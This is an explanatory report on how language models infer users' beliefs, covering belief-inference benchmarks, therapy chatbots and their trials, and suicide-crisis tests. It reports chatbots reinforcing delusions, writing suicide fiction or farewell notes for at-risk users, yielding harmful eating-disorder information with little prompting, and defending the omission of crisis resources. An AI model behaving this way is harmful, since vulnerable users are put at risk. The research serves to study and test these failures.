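In *BASIS*, Ruan and colleagues tested whether models help users, which takes more than predicting behaviour. Each scenario specifies what the user sees, believes and asks for, and what is really wrong. The programmer with the missing module is actually using the wrong Python environment, so a good assistant would check which environment is active instead of reinstalling the package.

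The 390 scenarios cover software, education, culture and personal preferences. The model receives what the user sees and asks for, but not the user's belief or the real fault. In the first setting, it simply has to help, and the researchers ask about the user's belief and background in separate conversations. In the second, a single prompt tells it to infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution. Another language model scores each solution by the percentage of items it satisfies on a checklist. These are the averages over the four subject areas:

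| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer the user's belief and use it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.41 | 37.45 | 13.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.60 | 31.21 | 11.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.47 | 11.20 | 5.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.55 | 37.94 | 5.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.32 | 47.55 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.81 | 15.72 | 1.91 |

Longer thinking alone doesn't explain the gain, since a general instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score only to 25.97. The content of the inference also matters. Solutions generally improved when the researchers supplied the user's true belief and background, and got worse on average when they supplied those of a user from another scenario.

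However, the models did not infer these users' beliefs especially well. GPT-5.6-Sol satisfied only 46% of the checklist items about the user's belief when asked about it separately, and 55% in the combined prompt. Some of its poor solutions must therefore come from misjudging the belief, whereas the models in *SimpleToM* almost always judged it correctly.

The models also had very little context. When GPT-5.6-Sol could also read ten earlier turns of the interaction, its solution score rose from 37.45 to 68.44, a much larger improvement than the instruction had produced. Ruan and colleagues tested these longer histories only with the instruction, so we don't know how much the instruction would add in a long conversation, where the user's mistake may already be obvious.

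One case does show a model reading the user correctly and still giving the wrong advice. A developer could not open a database from the command line and asked for a change to the way the tool reads the location of its security certificates. The small model Qwen3-8B correctly inferred that the developer blamed the file paths. It then adopted that belief as its own diagnosis without questioning it, and recommended changing the paths. The actual problem was that the certificate settings never reached the tool.

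### Real coding conversations

Ruan and colleagues also had experienced programmers read 100 conversations between real users and coding agents, models that can edit and run code themselves, to see how often this happens outside a test. In 47, the user's instructions were incomplete, incorrect or both. The programmers attributed 42 of these to something about the user, most often a limited view of the project.

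Following the user's instructions literally would not have completed the task in any of the 47 conversations, and in 19 it could not have worked at all. The agent still followed them literally in 22 conversations. In another 16, it asked a question based on the user's mistaken view of the problem. It noticed what was needed and acted on it in only 9 conversations (19.1%).

With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. The sample probably overstates how often instructions are flawed, because the researchers included only conversations of more than eight turns, and a poor first instruction may make a conversation longer. Half of the flawed instructions were only incomplete, and a user who leaves something out doesn't always believe something false. Still, the users and their projects were real, and an agent that asked a question had not always understood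 the problem.

### When the user states the belief outright

The models in *BASIS* had to infer the user's belief, but models can get a belief wrong even when the user states it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called KaBLE, which includes questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is always yes, whether or not p is true.

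The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covered 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user stated it in the first person. When the belief belonged to someone else ("Mary believes that..."), their accuracy dropped by only 1.6%. These models could evidently separate belief from fact, but when the false belief was the user's, they tended to correct it instead of answering the question.

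In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person questions with ten models whose settings are public, including the Qwen 3.5 family released in 2026. Newer models were not consistently better. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, acknowledged 93% of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged 33%. They did not test the leading commercial models, so how those models perform now is unknown.

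The models' written reasoning shows that they went wrong by checking whether a belief was true instead of whether the user held it. One user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Asked whether the user supposed this, Gemma 3 12B pointed out that it was Urban II and that the rulers were Muslim, and answered no. On false beliefs, models that checked the facts in this way were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those that did not.

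Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence telling the models that their job was to answer the question about the user's belief, not to check facts. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think" and "I am certain". Telling the models to check the facts lowered accuracy to 37.2%. Because the right answer is always "yes", some of the improvement could come from the models agreeing more readily. But the size of the change suggests that most of these models could already identify the belief and were answering a different question.

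The wording of a belief also made a large difference to whether models recognized it. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, but with "I seriously doubt", models did better on false claims.

### Why the inference goes unused

Some of the apparent failure in *BASIS* may come from the scoring. The instructions for writing the checklists require a model to refute the user's mistake explicitly. An assistant that quietly switched to the right Python environment would solve the problem but could lose points for not explaining the mistake. A prompt that tells the model to write about the user's belief makes such explanations more likely. The scorer, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the two models that gained most. Human scorers agreed closely with it on 300 answers, but they used the same checklists,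 so their agreement doesn't show whether the checklists reward the right thing. For the software scenarios, running the proposed fix to see whether the error disappears would be a better test.

This can't explain *SimpleToM* or *DialToM*, which are multiple-choice tests, or the coding conversations, where people judged what the agents did.

Another explanation is that models tend to follow instructions literally. This fits the 22 coding conversations in which the agent did as it was told, and it could also explain why a chatbot would voice concern for a user and then comply with a dangerous request. But Mary's story contains no instruction to obey, and in KaBLE the models make nearly the opposite mistake, correcting the user when they should just answer. To test this explanation, researchers could tell a model that it may depart from the user's request, without mentioning beliefs, and measure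 how much of the gain in *BASIS* this alone produces.

The best-supported explanation is that models often don't consider a person's mental state unless something prompts them to. It explains both the effect of reminders in *SimpleToM* and GPT-4.1's higher earnings in the employment game when it had to predict the employer's choice first. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably substitute for such a prompt. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that pushing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason harder lowered their scores on theory-of-mind tasks, although step-by-step prompts helped models without built-in reasoning.

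A reminder also picks out the one fact that matters, which a model in a real conversation has to do for itself. Saxena and colleagues therefore asked whether models lack some of the reasoning they need or have it and fail to use it. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, so its ordinary score understated what it could do. Even with help, it made many mistakes, and the researchers left open whether it also lacks some of the reasoning.

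Help that improves one kind of answer can also worsen another. When Saxena and colleagues gave Llama a related question and its answer as an example, its accuracy at predicting what people would do rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether they had acted reasonably fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A developer who improves one of these abilities would have to retest the other.

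## How do therapy chatbots use inferred mental states, and do patients improve?

Some therapy chatbots now write down what a user seems to believe and want before replying, so that the reply takes the user's state of mind into account. Clinicians who read the resulting conversations rate them well above those of ordinary chatbots. In trials, people who use therapy chatbots tend to report slightly less depression than people who don't, but the trials don't show whether accurate mental-state inference is the reason.

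### What a therapist does with an inference

Suppose a client says that her manager has given her a third project and that she is behind because she is slow. The therapist tries to see the situation as she does. Perhaps she believes that anyone else would cope, and wants someone to tell her otherwise. One sentence is weak evidence for this, so the therapist checks by saying, "It sounds as if you think your colleagues would manage." She can agree, or she can say that her colleagues are struggling too and that she is really afraid of losing her job.

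Her answer affects what the therapist does next. If she does think she is unusually slow, they might look together at the evidence for that, or if she fears dismissal, they might prepare for a conversation with the manager. A wrong guess does little harm at this point because the client can correct it before the therapist acts on it.

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a chatbot guided by a second language model, which tracked the conversation and the time. The second model told the chatbot when to move from getting acquainted to understanding the problem, then to an intervention, and finally to a polite ending. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on a scale designed for human therapists and found that the chatbot was strong on empathy but struggled to fit its techniques to the individual.

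### PsyProbe, from words to technique

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PsyProbe*, tried to connect the inference to the technique explicitly. PsyProbe is a Korean-language counselling chatbot for the exploration stage, in which a counsellor helps a client describe a problem before anyone tries to solve it. It runs on a general-purpose model, GPT-4o in the version that people tested, and a series of prompts takes each message through these steps:

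1. PsyProbe looks for four kinds of distorted thinking and copies out the words that reveal them. "It's over" suggests catastrophising, "always" overgeneralising, "my fault" excessive self-blame, and "must" a rigid sense of duty.
2. It sorts what the user has said under six headings: the current problem, what triggered it, what keeps it going, long-standing vulnerabilities, sources of strength, and the effect on daily life. A heading with no evidence in the text stays empty.
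3. From this evidence it derives the user's beliefs and desires, written as short phrases, and chooses one label for the user's intent.
4. It picks two techniques for the reply from a list of eight, which includes open questions, restating what the user said, affirming a strength and giving advice.
5. It drafts a reply, checks whether the question fits the conversation or repeats an earlier one, and revises it if necessary.

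PsyProbe uses "intent" to mean what the user needs from the next reply, which is narrower than the usual sense. Its four intent labels come from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. "Engaging" means the user needs empathy, "focusing" means the topic or goal needs clarifying, "evoking" means the user could explore a change, and "planning" means they are ready to agree on next steps. PsyProbe must choose one label and attaches no probability to it, so it classifies someone who wants both comfort and a plan as wanting only one of them.

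PsyProbe does have a way of handling doubt about the six headings. It gives each one a gap score, and the headings with the highest scores supply the candidates for its next question:

gap = 0.40 × missing + 0.45 × weak evidence + 0.20 × weak source + 0.15 × not updated

Each term is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, and the score cannot exceed 1. The researchers chose the weights from pilot sessions and a counsellor's advice. An entry based on the user's own words from an earlier message scores 0.15. An entry that PsyProbe has just guessed can score 0.65 (0.45 + 0.20), so PsyProbe will ask about the guess first. This is similar to the therapist trying out an interpretation, although PsyProbe can ask its question without telling the user what it guessed.

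In one conversation, an overworked user was deciding whether to ask for less work or transfer to another department. PsyProbe acknowledged that the user was torn, mentioned both options and asked what had prompted the idea of a transfer. The human counsellor said the user must have been longing to ask for less work, and asked whether they had ever tried to transfer.

In a test of PsyProbe, 27 people in South Korea discussed a personal problem in three sessions of up to 20 minutes each, one with PsyProbe, one with a certified human counsellor, and one with a plain GPT chatbot prompted to be empathetic and accepting. The order of the sessions was random.

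| | Plain GPT | PsyProbe | Human counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the core issue (1–5, rated by counsellor) | 1.15 | 3.37 | not rated |
| Quality of questions (0–2, rated by counsellor) | 0.95 | 1.44 | not rated |
| Share of utterances that were questions | 26.3% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Empathy (1–5, rated by participants) | 3.77 | 3.84 | 4.52 |
| Willingness to continue (0–2, rated by participants) | 0.33 | 1.19 | 1.59 |

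PsyProbe asked questions about as often as the counsellor did, and participants were much more willing to keep talking to it than to plain GPT. Some complained that plain GPT seemed to end the conversation too early. But participants found PsyProbe hardly more empathetic than plain GPT, which suggests that writing out someone's beliefs and desires doesn't by itself make a reply feel warmer.

The large difference in understanding is harder to interpret. The counsellor who gave the ratings had talked to the same participants, so they had a good basis for judging what was troubling them. But the counsellor could probably tell the two chatbots apart, because one asked three times as many questions. The counsellor could also judge understanding only from the replies, and plain GPT may have inferred more than its replies showed.

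Park and colleagues also removed parts of PsyProbe to see what each contributed. Without the first three steps, its replies were slightly less similar to the counsellor's (0.548 instead of 0.554 on a measure of similarity in meaning). These steps include the search for distorted thinking and the six headings, so the comparison doesn't show what inferring beliefs and desires added. In the evaluation, they also didn't ask participants whether they held the beliefs that PsyProbe attributed to them.

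### Limbic's "cognitive layer"

Limbic, a British company that sells mental health software, has tested a similar idea in a larger trial, published in *Nature Medicine*. Its "cognitive layer" is a proprietary program that sits between the user and a language model. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial*, the program checks each message for emotional states, safety concerns and clinical patterns, then reviews and revises the model's draft reply. These categories are broader than PsyProbe's beliefs and desires, and include judgements about what treatment the person needs.

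The company gives its own account in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 227 people had a live text session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to recognise and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a plain language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model with the layer, or a licensed therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the anonymised transcripts on the standard scale of CBT competence, without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

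The four models scored 43% higher on average with the layer than without it, and all improved by a similar amount. Clinicians preferred the version with the layer 83% of the time on criteria such as structure, clinical reasoning and avoiding harm. Limbic also reports that 74.3% of its AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions, which presumably means they passed a score only one human session in ten reached. Users' ratings of the therapeutic relationship did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the therapists.

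The most informative comparison in the trial is between the same model with and without the layer, because any difference must come from the layer. But the layer does several things at once, so the 43% can't be credited to better inference alone. The comparison with human therapists is weaker because only six took part, and they had to type, without the tone of voice and facial expressions they would normally use.

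Limbic also ran the trial of its own product. Blind rating protects against raters favouring the company, but they can still find a wrong interpretation convincing, as the experts in the study by Shu and colleagues often did.

Limbic has also analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users of its app. Of the users with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered over about ten weeks, compared with 33% of those with less. This difference is only weak evidence that the layer helps people recover. Nobody assigned users to high or low exposure. The layer is most active in structured therapy sessions, and people who persist with them may be more motivated or less ill to begin with. Some users were also seeing a human therapist through Britain's National Health Service.

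### Do symptoms fall?

The first trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College. The four-week trial included 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Of these, 106 used Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among users diagnosed with depression. Users also said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional.

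The 51% improvement is a change within one group, and some of those people would have improved anyway. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average improvement of 16% in the control groups of therapy trials. Therabot's users did better than the waiting list, but people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so a trial like this measures the benefit of the whole experience, including the attention and the hope that it will work.

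Three trials published in 2026 are easier to compare because they used the same questionnaires for depression (maximum score 27) and anxiety (maximum score 21). *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared the therapy chatbot ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared the chatbot Kai with group therapy and a waiting list. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial of a chatbot that gave health advice to pregnant women and new parents. Negative numbers in the table mean chatbot users ended up with fewer symptoms than the comparison group.

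| Chatbot, participants and length | Compared with | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMind, 147 adults, 3 weeks | No treatment | −2.67 | −1.98 (not significant) |
| ChatMind, same trial | ChatGPT | −0.19 (not significant) | −0.57 (not significant) |
| Kai, 995 students, 12 weeks | Waiting list | −1.99 | −2.15 |
| Kai, same trial | Group therapy | similar | −2.17 |
| Maternal health chatbot, 400 people, 12 months | Monthly children's books | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |

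ChatMind uses solution-focused therapy, in which the client describes a problem and then looks for a small step that would improve it. Kuta asked people to complete nine sessions with ChatMind or have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Both groups improved more on the depression questionnaire than people who received nothing, but by less than the roughly 3.3 points that clinicians usually count as a noticeable benefit.

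ChatMind and ChatGPT may still differ in their effects. The trial was small, only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, and the results are compatible with an advantage of more than two points for either chatbot. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and followed a fixed format. The participants were neither receiving nor seeking psychiatric treatment, so the results may not apply to patients.

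Kai did better in a much larger trial. Students could message it at any time for twelve weeks, and it offered exercises, journaling and daily check-ins as well as conversation. It reduced anxiety and improved well-being more than weekly group therapy led by psychologists. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, gives some reasons for caution. Shoshani is the chief psychologist of the company that makes Kai, students reported their own symptoms, and many had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up. Group therapy also reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so Kai did better than a treatment that was not working for anxiety in this trial. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic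 approaches*, lists a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which should be a harder test.

The maternal health trial found no benefit after a year. Its participants did not have to be anxious or depressed to enrol, which left less room for improvement, and the chatbot wasn't designed as a therapist. Those who used it most slept longer but were more anxious, perhaps because anxious people asked more questions.

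*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a trial of the chatbot Wysa among people waiting for therapy in London. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 people took part and 30 of them dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, suggest a modest effect on depression and little or none on anxiety. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, describes a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI that found an average effect on depression of 0.21 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the typical chatbot user ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. With a stricter statistical method, the plausible range for this effect included zero. The effect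 on anxiety, 0.14, was not statistically significant. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of CBT chatbots and found a larger effect on depression, 0.40, but almost none on anxiety. Kai's result for anxiety is therefore unusual.

The reviewers disagree about how good the trials are. The first meta-analysis judged 14 of its 20 trials to be at high risk of bias. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, which covers a different set of trials, judged none of its 11 to be at high risk. It still rated the certainty of the evidence on depression as very low, because the results were inconsistent and imprecise and trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

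### Was it the inference that helped?

These trials can show whether people felt better after using a chatbot than they would have otherwise, but not why, because each chatbot offered many things at once. Students who used Kai may have benefited from pausing for a daily check-in, doing the exercises, or having something to turn to at midnight. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, acknowledge that little is known about which therapeutic processes lead to improvement with chatbots.

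The comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT comes closest to testing a single component, but that component was the structure of the therapy. The comparison can't isolate the effect of inference, because ChatGPT also infers what its users feel. To isolate it, researchers would have to give two groups the same chatbot and exercises, and vary only how accurately the chatbot inferred what users felt. They would also have to ask users whether the inferences were right. A fall in symptoms wouldn't show this, because general advice to sleep, exercise and see friends can help someone the chatbot has misunderstood.

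### Is feeling understood enough?

Mentalisation theory gives a reason to think that accuracy should matter. Clinicians use "mentalising" to mean the ability to understand one's own and other people's mental states. The psychologists Peter Fonagy and Elizabeth Allison argued in 2014 that therapy works partly by restoring epistemic trust, the willingness to accept what another person says as reliable and relevant to oneself. People whose caregivers neglected or mistreated them may have learned to discount what others tell them, so even excellent advice has little effect.

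According to the theory, this changes when a therapist describes the client's experience in a way the client recognises. The client concludes that the therapist understands their point of view and may therefore have something useful to say. They become more open to the therapist's suggestions, and eventually to learning from people outside therapy. If the therapist got the client badly wrong, the client would not recognise the description and this process would not start.

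Proponents of the theory doubt that a chatbot can fully supply this. The client is supposed to feel that another mind has tried to understand theirs, and a chatbot has no life experience to draw on and nothing to lose if it gets them wrong. When a therapist notices a misunderstanding and corrects it, the client learns that a relationship can survive one, but the client may not learn this from a chatbot's apology. Trust that comes too easily is also a danger, because a fluent system can win it by agreeing with everything the client says.

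One reply is that the theory depends on what the client perceives. If someone recognises themselves in a description and becomes more willing to listen, it may not matter whether a mind produced it. Several studies are consistent with this. Kai's users found it as warm and professional as the students in group therapy found their therapists, and those who felt a stronger bond with it improved more. But in the meta-analysis that Yesil describes, generative chatbots showed more empathy than scripted ones without building a stronger relationship than the other conversational programs they were compared with.

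The study by Hull and colleagues has the advantage of measuring users' relationship with the chatbot before the outcome. They followed 305 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where Hull and Zhang work. After two weeks, users rated statements such as "I believe Ash understands what I am trying to accomplish." Those who gave higher ratings had improved more by week six, although the ratings accounted for only about 9% of the variation in depression and 11% in anxiety. Some users may have rated Ash highly because they already felt better by week two. The study also had no control group, and it measured only whether users felt understood, not whether Ash had understood them.

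Mentalisation theory also predicts that if a chatbot restores epistemic trust, its users will become more open to other people, and testing this could help to settle the matter. Ash's users reported less loneliness and more support from friends and family, and the change lasted to the final survey at ten weeks, but without a control group we can't tell how much of it was due to Ash. Kai's users, however, became less likely to say that they would seek traditional therapy, perhaps because they no longer needed it or because they had come to prefer a chatbot to a person.

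Some users notice when a chatbot misreads them. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed users and found that 30 respondents (11%) had had negative experiences, and feeling misunderstood was one of the main kinds. Users who feel misunderstood can rephrase what they said or stop using the chatbot. But someone whose chatbot has endorsed a delusion or overlooked a plan for suicide may feel completely understood, and would probably rate it highly.

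## Do chatbots notice when a user is in danger, and how often do they raise false alarms?

Leading chatbots now usually notice when a user says outright that they are thinking of suicide, and they very rarely encourage it. They are less reliable when the signs of danger are indirect, or when the user asks for help with something, such as a story, that may be about their own death. Even when they recognise a crisis, they often leave out some of the help clinicians would want them to give. There is much less evidence on false alarms, but because so few users are suicidal in any given week, even a very accurate detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

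Leaving a person in crisis with an untested chatbot would be unethical, so researchers mostly use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person with set symptoms or aims, and have another model grade the chatbot's replies.

### When the user says it outright

The largest of these tests, published by the San Francisco nonprofit Transluce in August 2026, covers more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges checked the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Transluce made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic shared from their users' chats.

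Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Compared with older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, they put users in touch with human support significantly more often and reinforced delusions and mania less.

The comparison with older models is imperfect because developers had already withdrawn those models from their consumer apps. Transluce could test them only through the interface that programmers use, without any safeguards the apps had added. It tested current models both ways and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that point users to help.

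It is also hard to estimate how many people "almost never" would mean. If 50,000 conversations were spread evenly, each variant would get about 650. A model that made no serious mistakes in 650 conversations could have a true error rate as high as 0.46% (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of trials). *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. An error rate of 0.46% would affect about 5,500 of them every week. The real number is probably lower, since many of the simulated users were hard cases, but the test is too small to confirm that.

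Developers have also worked harder on suicide than on other dangers. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes tests of eight popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots lacked such safeguards for nearly every other condition, from eating disorders and substance use to bipolar disorder and insomnia, and researchers got detailed harmful information with very little prompting. Northeastern University reports that the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek failed on 81% of sensitive questions, while Grok did as well as Claude Sonnet.

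The 81% failure rate doesn't necessarily contradict Transluce's results, because the two studies measured different things. The Northeastern researchers tried to extract harmful information from models, whereas Transluce examined how models treat a simulated person in crisis. A model can respond well to someone who says they want to die and still give dangerous advice to someone with an eating disorder.

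### When the danger is behind an ordinary request

Many of the worrying replies that remain in Transluce's results come from models treating the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models still help write fiction about suicide when the details suggest that the story may be about the user, which Transluce considers a grey area. Transluce found few instances of models helping someone prepare for death, but in those few the models also tended to treat the request as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note.

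Press coverage was harsher. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that most models are too willing to help with both stories and farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's own summary, however, suggests that help with farewell notes is now much rarer than help with stories. Its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind such requests. She also said that during the research, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

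These requests are hard to interpret because people in very different states can use the same words. Most people who write about suicide in a novel are presumably in no danger, and someone who asks for a farewell letter may be emigrating. A model has to consider everything else the user has said, but the request draws attention to the writing task rather than the user. In earlier tests, coding agents often followed a flawed instruction literally when they should have asked what the user was trying to achieve, and a chatbot that does the same here could contribute to a user's death.

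Replies increasingly mix helpful and harmful content. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the story or note anyway. This is better than supplying it without comment, as older models were more likely to do. But a grader that checked only for a helpline number would count the reply as safe.

Clinicians found a similar weakness when they wrote the conversations themselves. The Seattle company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tested six leading models on them. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the models generally did well when the risk was explicit, but almost all of them struggled with subtler signs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall, and GPT-5.2 was the most consistent at avoiding harmful replies.

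All six did worse on eating disorders, which people often present as discipline, fitness or healthy living. A model trained to be helpful tends to comply when someone asks for a very restrictive diet plan. To refuse, or at least ask why, it has to infer that the person's goal is itself a symptom. AI companies pay mpathic to improve how their models handle high-risk conversations, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems. But Transluce found a similar difference between obvious and less obvious danger.

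### Can a model grade another model's replies?

These results depend on the graders and, when researchers simulate the users, on how realistic those users are. The best public check of both was done on VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests a chatbot with 100 fictional people who differ in age, history, level of risk and how openly they talk about suicide. A language model plays each person in conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. Another model then answers up to 35 questions about the chatbot's replies, starting with the most serious possible failures. It rates whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, responded supportively and was open about the limits of AI.

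Bentley and colleagues compared an earlier version of the test with the judgement of six clinicians, all employed by Spring Health. Three of them rated each of 90 conversations between simulated users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The grading model agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (0.81 versus 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

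The chatbots' most common serious failure was never asking whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The grading model found a high potential for harm for this reason in half of the conversations. The chatbot's replies in these conversations give little indication of whether it suspected the danger or missed it completely.

A good average score can hide sharp disagreements about individual replies. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was that one rated a reply as best practice and the other rated it as having a high potential for harm. Depending on the model, the grading models also missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that a majority of clinicians put in the most harmful category. GPT-4o, the main grader, was too harsh almost as often as it was too lenient, so it probably estimated the overall failure rate better than it judged individual conversations.

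The simulated users were less convincing than the grading. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote several grammatical paragraphs per message and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues have since told them to write more like their characters and to leave if the chatbot is no longer useful, and many now end the conversation in apparent frustration. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians typically rated the realism of the users' communication 3 out of 5. More importantly for research on hints, the users often disclosed more or less than their instructions specified. Clinicians' ratings of how open a user was matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time.

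The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the level specified in the simulated users' instructions 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinicians rated the risk lower than specified. Either the simulated users understated the danger or the clinicians missed it, and we can't tell which because there is no real person to ask. If experienced clinicians can underestimate the risk after reading a whole conversation, any system that has only the text may be unable to avoid missing some users' states.

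### Recognising a crisis without giving the full help

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reports on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. A detailed study from the same month found the same pattern and shows how serious these failures are.

For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, clinicians also finalised a checklist of what a good reply should contain, giving the most important items more weight. A model drafted most of the checklists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its items and added 1,731 of their own. Three language models then graded the replies of 25 leading models against the checklists.

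The median model satisfied 71.4% of the weighted items and the best model 88.4%. The table shows how the models did on each kind of item. The best score in each row may come from a different model.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
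| Offer specific resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving help. The low score for disclaimers is the least worrying, because the drafting model had to put a disclaimer item on every checklist, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one. The score for recognition may be slightly too low, because clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can show recognition through its content. Still, some models do miss the crisis itself. Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only 20.2% of the recognition items.

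Rein and colleagues found that models missed at least one item about resources, such as a specific crisis service or a safety step, in 35.3% of the conversations where they had satisfied every recognition item. For the strongest model, the figure was 15.9%. These are failures to act on a correct inference, like those in *SimpleToM*.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in which a model had missed an item. They found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route. If the sample is representative, models offered no human help in about 2% of the conversations in which they had fully recognised the crisis (35.3% × 5.5%). That is still a serious failure, but it is far less common than missing an item, which happened in 35.3% of those conversations.

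The models often seemed to rate their incomplete replies as good enough. The researchers showed each of 22 models a reply it had written that failed an item on the clinicians' checklist, alongside a reply that satisfied the item, and asked which was the better message to send. They then revealed the item and asked which reply satisfied it. For 85.0% of the weight the models had lost, they chose correctly once they saw the item but had not preferred that reply beforehand. Only 4.1% of the lost weight was on items where they couldn't tell the two replies apart. For items about resources, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving the resource out. The models might sometimes be right, since a helpline number isn't always the best thing to say next. The study can't settle this because it treats the clinicians' checklist as the standard.

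Longer replies also score higher on the checklists. Replies from the top-scoring model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. (In 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, where the study's authors work.) A longer reply has more chances to satisfy an item, but a person in crisis may not read it. Chatbots lose marks on VERA-MH for offering resources in an overwhelming or indigestible way, so a reply that scores well on the checklists could score worse there.

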